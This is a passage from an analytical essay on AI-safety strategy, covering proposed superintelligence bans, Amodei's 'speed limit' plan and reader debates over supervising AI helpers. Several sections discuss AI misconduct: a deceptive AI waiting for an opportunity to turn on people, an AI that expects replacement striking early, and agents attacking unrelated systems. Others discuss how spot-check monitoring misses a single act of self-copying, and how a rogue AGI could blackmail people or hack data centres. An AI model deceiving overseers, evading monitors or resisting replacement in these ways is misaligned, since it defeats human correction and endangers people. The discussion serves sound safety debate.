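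In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines the aims of both halves of Byrnes's coalition. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could ever develop or deploy superintelligent AI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had set rules for it. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would seek agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

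The bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists "precursor" traits it would forbid, including the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile reading, points out that another is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. The bill might therefore outlaw AI that companies already use. It would also forbid anyone to possess or fund a system with even one of these traits, which on paper includes a hobbyist running one on a gaming card. If Byrnes is right about the hardware, enforcing this would eventually require the house-to-house searches that he thinks will never happen.

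Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a much milder measure, a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for it because AI was increasingly building its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Studying current models during the delay would be the second plan that Byrnes asks for, although it will be less useful if the dangerous AI turns out to work differently from LLMs.

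In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considered a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Amodei proposed that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days and delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the 14 days could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

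Häggström thought 14 days so inadequate that he revised his image to a car slowing from 90 to 85. He supposed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models would come between the take-off of self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks. Under the proposed law, the six waits would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei hoped for but much less than Lifland thinks necessary.

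Amodei's plan is best understood as Vision 1 at a slower pace. He wants to keep building AI that people can steer, but to give its makers enough time to do it properly. But the heads of the companies that Byrnes placed in Vision 1 have changed their position. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and that by October 2025 none had signed that year's statement calling for restrictions on superintelligence. Amodei signed the July 2026 letter, and OpenAI endorsed it. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman spoke of the "need" to slow AI down in the same week. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no company had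 solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

Altman and Musk also welcomed Amodei's September plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Limiting every company's pace could protect the leader's position, but competition also discourages each company from slowing down alone. The executives' support for binding rules could therefore reflect sincere fear, self-interest, or both.

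Amodei's speed limits and the employees' letter both concern frontier companies, which few outsiders can match as long as powerful AI needs enormous data centres. Byrnes expects that a new kind of AI, once it showed any promise, would need at most about 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, which a team of 30 could complete in a year. If that team did not look like a frontier company, it might never have to wait 14 or 90 days before taking the next step.

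## Where the visions part, and how readers responded

Slowing down the large AI companies helps most if dangerous AI will come from them and people can supervise it in the meantime. Byrnes doubts both conditions. Several readers who commented on *Four visions of Transformative AI success* thought he had misjudged what supervision would involve, starting with what the AI helpers would be like.

### The line between helpers and autonomous AIs

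The longest comment came from a reader who thought the post made helper AIs sound tamer than their supporters expect. This reader imagined a helper working on a research project for the equivalent of many months without human contact. Other AIs would probably watch it, but people might look at only 1% of its work and see none of it for long stretches. The reader admitted that people who favour Vision 1 don't always picture anything so extreme, but thought they should.

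The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose a project is a chain of tasks, and AIs take over a share *f* of the work, measured by the time it used to take. Even if the AIs finish their share instantly, people still need 1 − *f* of the original time for the rest, so the project can go at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work can at most double the speed, and automating 90% can at most multiply it by ten. The thirtyfold speed-up the reader had in mind would require AIs to do at least 29/30 of the work, or about 97%.

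Real AIs take time, which further raises the share of the work they would have to do. If they worked 100 times as fast as people, that share would be about 97.6%. If they worked only 30 times as fast, they would have to do everything. In a project that once took 30 months, people would have at most one month for all the tasks that hold up the rest, including any checking the AIs have to wait for.

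The reader suspected that autonomous AIs would also use human labour for a while, so the two visions might involve similar amounts of independence. They would differ in how much control people kept. A helper's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay on a server that its owner can turn off. People can monitor everything that goes in and out, and retrain the AI if they dislike its behaviour. The reader added that a deceptive AI might behave well until it had a good opportunity to turn on people, so they could be in danger even if they understood everything they had seen so far.

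Byrnes found this helpful and replied with his examples of the solar cell and the fundamentalists, which show that he cared more about an AI's goals than about how long it works alone. He thought the reader was considering only two possibilities, an AI that does the ordinary work people want and an AI that is plotting to take over. He pointed to a "third murky domain", in which a person wants something they might reject on reflection, and their conclusion could depend on how someone framed the question. The reader agreed that they differed in emphasis.

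The two standards can give different answers about the same AI. Another reader was trying to build an AI that would think independently but act only by talking to people, who might well ignore it at first. Its owners could switch it off at any time, but it would form its own view of what is best. An off switch is also little help in Byrnes's murky domain, because people who can't tell good persuasion from bad won't know when to use it.

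Byrnes tentatively concluded from this that societies won't get through the arrival of power-seeking AGI with many people wrong about important things, even though they have always managed to cope with such errors before. The only option might then be a shift of power, possibly an aggressive one, towards a group of humans or autonomous AIs with more accurate beliefs. He didn't explain how anyone else could tell which group that was.

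Another reader pointed out that someone can easily turn a helper into an autonomous AI. Byrnes agreed that this could produce a dangerous one, but said that making a good one would first require solving ambitious value learning. The same reader expected versions of the first three visions to coexist, since people have different beliefs and goals, so achieving only one would require strict worldwide enforcement. The reader hoped that partly aligned helpers would assist with that enforcement and stamp out rogue AIs, giving people temporary safety in which to improve alignment, enhance human brains or emulate them. This plan needs helpers, enhancement and a ban on some kinds of AI all at once, so the visions look more like parts of one strategy than alternatives.

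### Whether competition ends supervision

Byrnes fears that companies that let their AIs make fast decisions will outgrow those that insist on checking the decisions. One reader, who agreed that the line between the visions is blurred, doubted that autonomous AIs would have this advantage. The reader argued that someone could ask an AI for a plan to cure cancer, check the plan, and then tell the AI to carry it out. If people step in only at the key points of big plans, removing those people gains almost nothing.

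Approval delays matter more when AIs work faster. A month of checking adds little to a project that takes ten years. If AIs could do the same project in a month, the check would double the time, and a rival who skipped it would finish first. The reader's argument is therefore strongest where physical processes limit the speed of work, as in trials of a cancer drug, and weakest in software and AI research.

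The writer of the longest comment called the question complicated and empirical, and said that adequately supervising 1% of an AI's actions is enough to rule out some dangers. Random checks work well against misconduct that an AI has to repeat. If it quietly sabotaged 500 pieces of research, inspectors who checked a random 1% of its work would have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one. But if a single act, such as copying itself to an outside computer, does all the damage, they would miss it 99 times in 100. The commenter also conceded that adequate supervision is hard, and might be much harder if AIs have to do things nobody understands to compete.

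In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that spot checks would fail for an AI that keeps learning as it works. He imagines an AI that has spent six months working out the strategy and organisation of a new company. Every decision builds on what it learned in those months, so a supervisor can't judge any one decision in isolation. Learning enough to judge it would be hardly any easier than redoing the project. If the supervisor is a weaker AI, the new ideas it has to absorb might also change its motives. The objection applies less to today's LLMs, whose weights stay fixed while they work.

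The leading companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that when researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

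These figures are far below 97%. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, Anthropic's research would have gone at most 1.35 times as fast. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic did not measure a share of working time and people supervised the work that Claude led. Still, people were clearly doing a great deal of the work in late 2026, and competition had not driven them out.

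The speed of the change is more worrying, since Claude's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to the filing, each engineer also contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. Someone responsible for 45 times as much code can't read it as closely as before, unless AIs do most of the reading. Supervision could therefore become much less thorough without any company deciding to give it up.

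### Defending against an out-of-control AGI

Even if every responsible company supervised its helpers well, somebody else might build an AGI that nobody controls. Byrnes said that whether helpers could deal with such an AGI was a major point of disagreement, and that he had seen little work on it. His own attempt, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, October 2022), argued that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Attacking may be easier than defending. People may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the good AGIs may lack resources. They might also have to prevent anyone from building a bad AGI, which is a much bigger task than repelling an attack.

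Byrnes thought better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society were unlikely to be enough. The remaining options were extreme: forcibly preventing all AGIs, building an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe, or relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning they might not let people correct them or switch them off. He considered all of these unlikely to happen. Safe AGIs strong enough for the job are difficult to build, responsible people would be reluctant to use them aggressively, and small mistakes could be disastrous.

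Supporters of defence reply that no single layer has to be perfect. Layers such as secure computers, early detection of new diseases, protected power grids and close monitoring of AIs could each stop some of the attacks that got through the others. Defenders would also have money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. The first attacker might also be weak. The philosopher Toby Ord has observed that an AI that expects its developers to replace it within months may have to strike as soon as it has any chance of winning. People could survive such an attack and learn from it.

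But layers of defence help only if the attacker has to get past all of them. An AI that could take over with a single biological weapon would not also need to defeat the cybersecurity experts. Defenders also have to obey the law, while an out-of-control AI can rob banks, hack into data centres and blackmail people.

Byrnes's pessimism also depends on assuming that alignment is hard, or that an aligned AI performs much worse than an unaligned one. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he admits that his 2022 argument assumed this in various places. He says he can understand the optimists better if he imagines that Claude keeps getting smarter, its oddities disappear, and users can make it care about their long-term interests simply by telling it to. In that world, people could trust their defenders, and the defenders would be about as capable as the attackers. This would greatly reduce two of his four difficulties,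 the lack of trust and the lack of resources.

Even if alignment is easy, an AI that obeys its owner can attack others on its owner's orders. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* compares a world with many such AGIs to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but the first to attack would probably win, by hiding while its AGI rapidly improved itself, and the losers would have no chance to retaliate. The post therefore predicts that the first groups with AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act to stop others from building it, even if this is risky.

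Byrnes thinks the situation in Vision 2 would be less dire, because good autonomous AIs could invent technology, copy themselves and self-improve without waiting for people. But if AI helpers can also work alone for months, as the longest comment supposes, they would have much of the same advantage. Their weakness would then be mostly political, because their owners would have to authorise strong action before the danger had done visible harm.

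### Whether transformative AI will resemble language models

Nearly everything so far depends on how much warning people will get. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicted that LLMs would never become superintelligent, whatever developers added to them, and that people would find out "quite soon" whether he was right. He expected LLMs to remain productivity tools, like Google or a software library, rather than become autonomous researchers comparable to humans.

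His main reason was that imitating human writing gives LLMs impressive abilities quickly, but also naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. Children who grow up without any grammatical language invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, whereas an LLM trained without grammatical text would never produce any. He expects the next kind of AI to be more like AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to go far beyond it.

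Byrnes therefore guesses that the new kind of AI will go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps in a single training run of a couple of weeks. This might happen while its developers are still testing it, before it has become a product, and in a world that otherwise looks much as it does today. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast that also predicts very fast change, assumes that the same progress will take millions of person-years of research.

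A formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains how the two forecasts can both be fast:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Forecasters who focus on LLMs expect recalcitrance to rise steeply but think AIs doing research will increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once somebody finds the right method, so progress would be sudden even if AIs did none of the research.

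Christiano has argued that an AI's abilities should improve gradually, because developers can make up for what it lacks before it reaches human level by running it faster or running more copies. Byrnes replies that something would then have to hold progress back for years after the AI has become impressive, and he can't see what that would be. His failure to think of an obstacle is fairly weak evidence, since engineers often discover obstacles only when they run into them.

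### The forecast after the results of 2026

Recent results have challenged the prediction about research the most. In the spring of 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that the model proved the conjecture by a method no human had thought of, which experts believe may have further uses. Weeks later OpenAI used AI to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points in a plane, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

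An AI that finds a new and useful mathematical method is probably not limited to what people already know, at least in mathematics. Byrnes argued in 2025 that a simple idea can stay undiscovered for a long time even when the reward for finding it is large, and he thinks AI itself is missing such an idea. If AI can find methods that mathematicians have overlooked, it is less safe to assume that it will do little to help find the missing idea.

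The company figures support the same conclusion. According to them, AI leads a quarter of a company's research, which nobody would say of a software library. But OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person a few hours, and a person had chosen those tasks. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, this part of Byrnes's forecast will be wrong.

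Byrnes answered some of this in June 2026, in a note added to an older post where he had written about LLMs reaching a "plateau", a word he now regretted. He pointed out that chess programs keep getting better but will never take over the world. Similarly, he argued, LLMs may improve indefinitely at some things while always being bad at others that an AI would need to transform the world. He told readers in the discussion that LLMs would always be worse than humans at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI. One reader accepted this for the models of 2026 but thought there was a fairly smooth path from them to dangerous AGI, and that companies might follow it within several years.

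Elsewhere Byrnes distinguishes between learning with an automatic judge and learning without one, a distinction that applies to many of the mathematical results. When a reader mentioned a system whose proofs a computer program checked, he replied that humans did mathematics long before such programs existed. People can notice on their own that an idea is wrong, remember the correction and build on it. He doubts that LLMs left to themselves could invent useful concepts and store them in their own weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see the lack of this continual learning as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, and perhaps the biggest.

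The chess comparison makes Byrnes's position easier to defend but harder to test, because LLMs' success in mathematics no longer counts against it as long as they still lack something essential. His position could still be proved wrong, because he has named things LLMs will never do if he is right, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He has never published his full case against LLMs and doesn't plan to. He allows that they might take over the world without becoming superintelligent, although he would bet against it.

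The prediction of a cheap and sudden successor to LLMs remains untested as of 2026, because no such AI has appeared. Its absence tells us little, since Byrnes would expect it to look unimpressive until shortly before it became dangerous. The need for a new method is not in itself a reason to relax. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGI and asks how much of a new paradigm is needed. It lists the landmarks on the way to current LLMs, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. A successor that kept most of these would require far fewer new discoveries than one that started again from the neural networks of the 1950s.

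If LLMs become good researchers, they might find their own successor. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely but says it would hardly change his concern about what happens afterwards. It would matter for defence, however, because the new AI would arrive in a world where millions of capable LLMs could already have spent years repairing computer systems and studying alignment. Christiano hopes that aligned AIs will use up the opportunities a hostile AI could exploit to grow quickly, such as poorly protected chips. Byrnes replies that a much more intelligent AI would find opportunities its predecessors had missed.

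Byrnes expects only two uses of AI to help once the new kind exists: a pivotal act, and a very powerful AI with good motives that does what it thinks best. If developers publish how the new AI works, others will copy it too quickly for anyone to prepare. If they keep it secret, outsiders can't assess the danger or help with alignment. A developer with a long lead could go slowly, but Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best. He also expects that any AI of the new kind able to help with alignment would find it easier to invent superintelligence. The argument depends almost entirely on a sudden change. If progress takes many years, or if LLMs can do much of the alignment research beforehand, people with AI helpers have other options.
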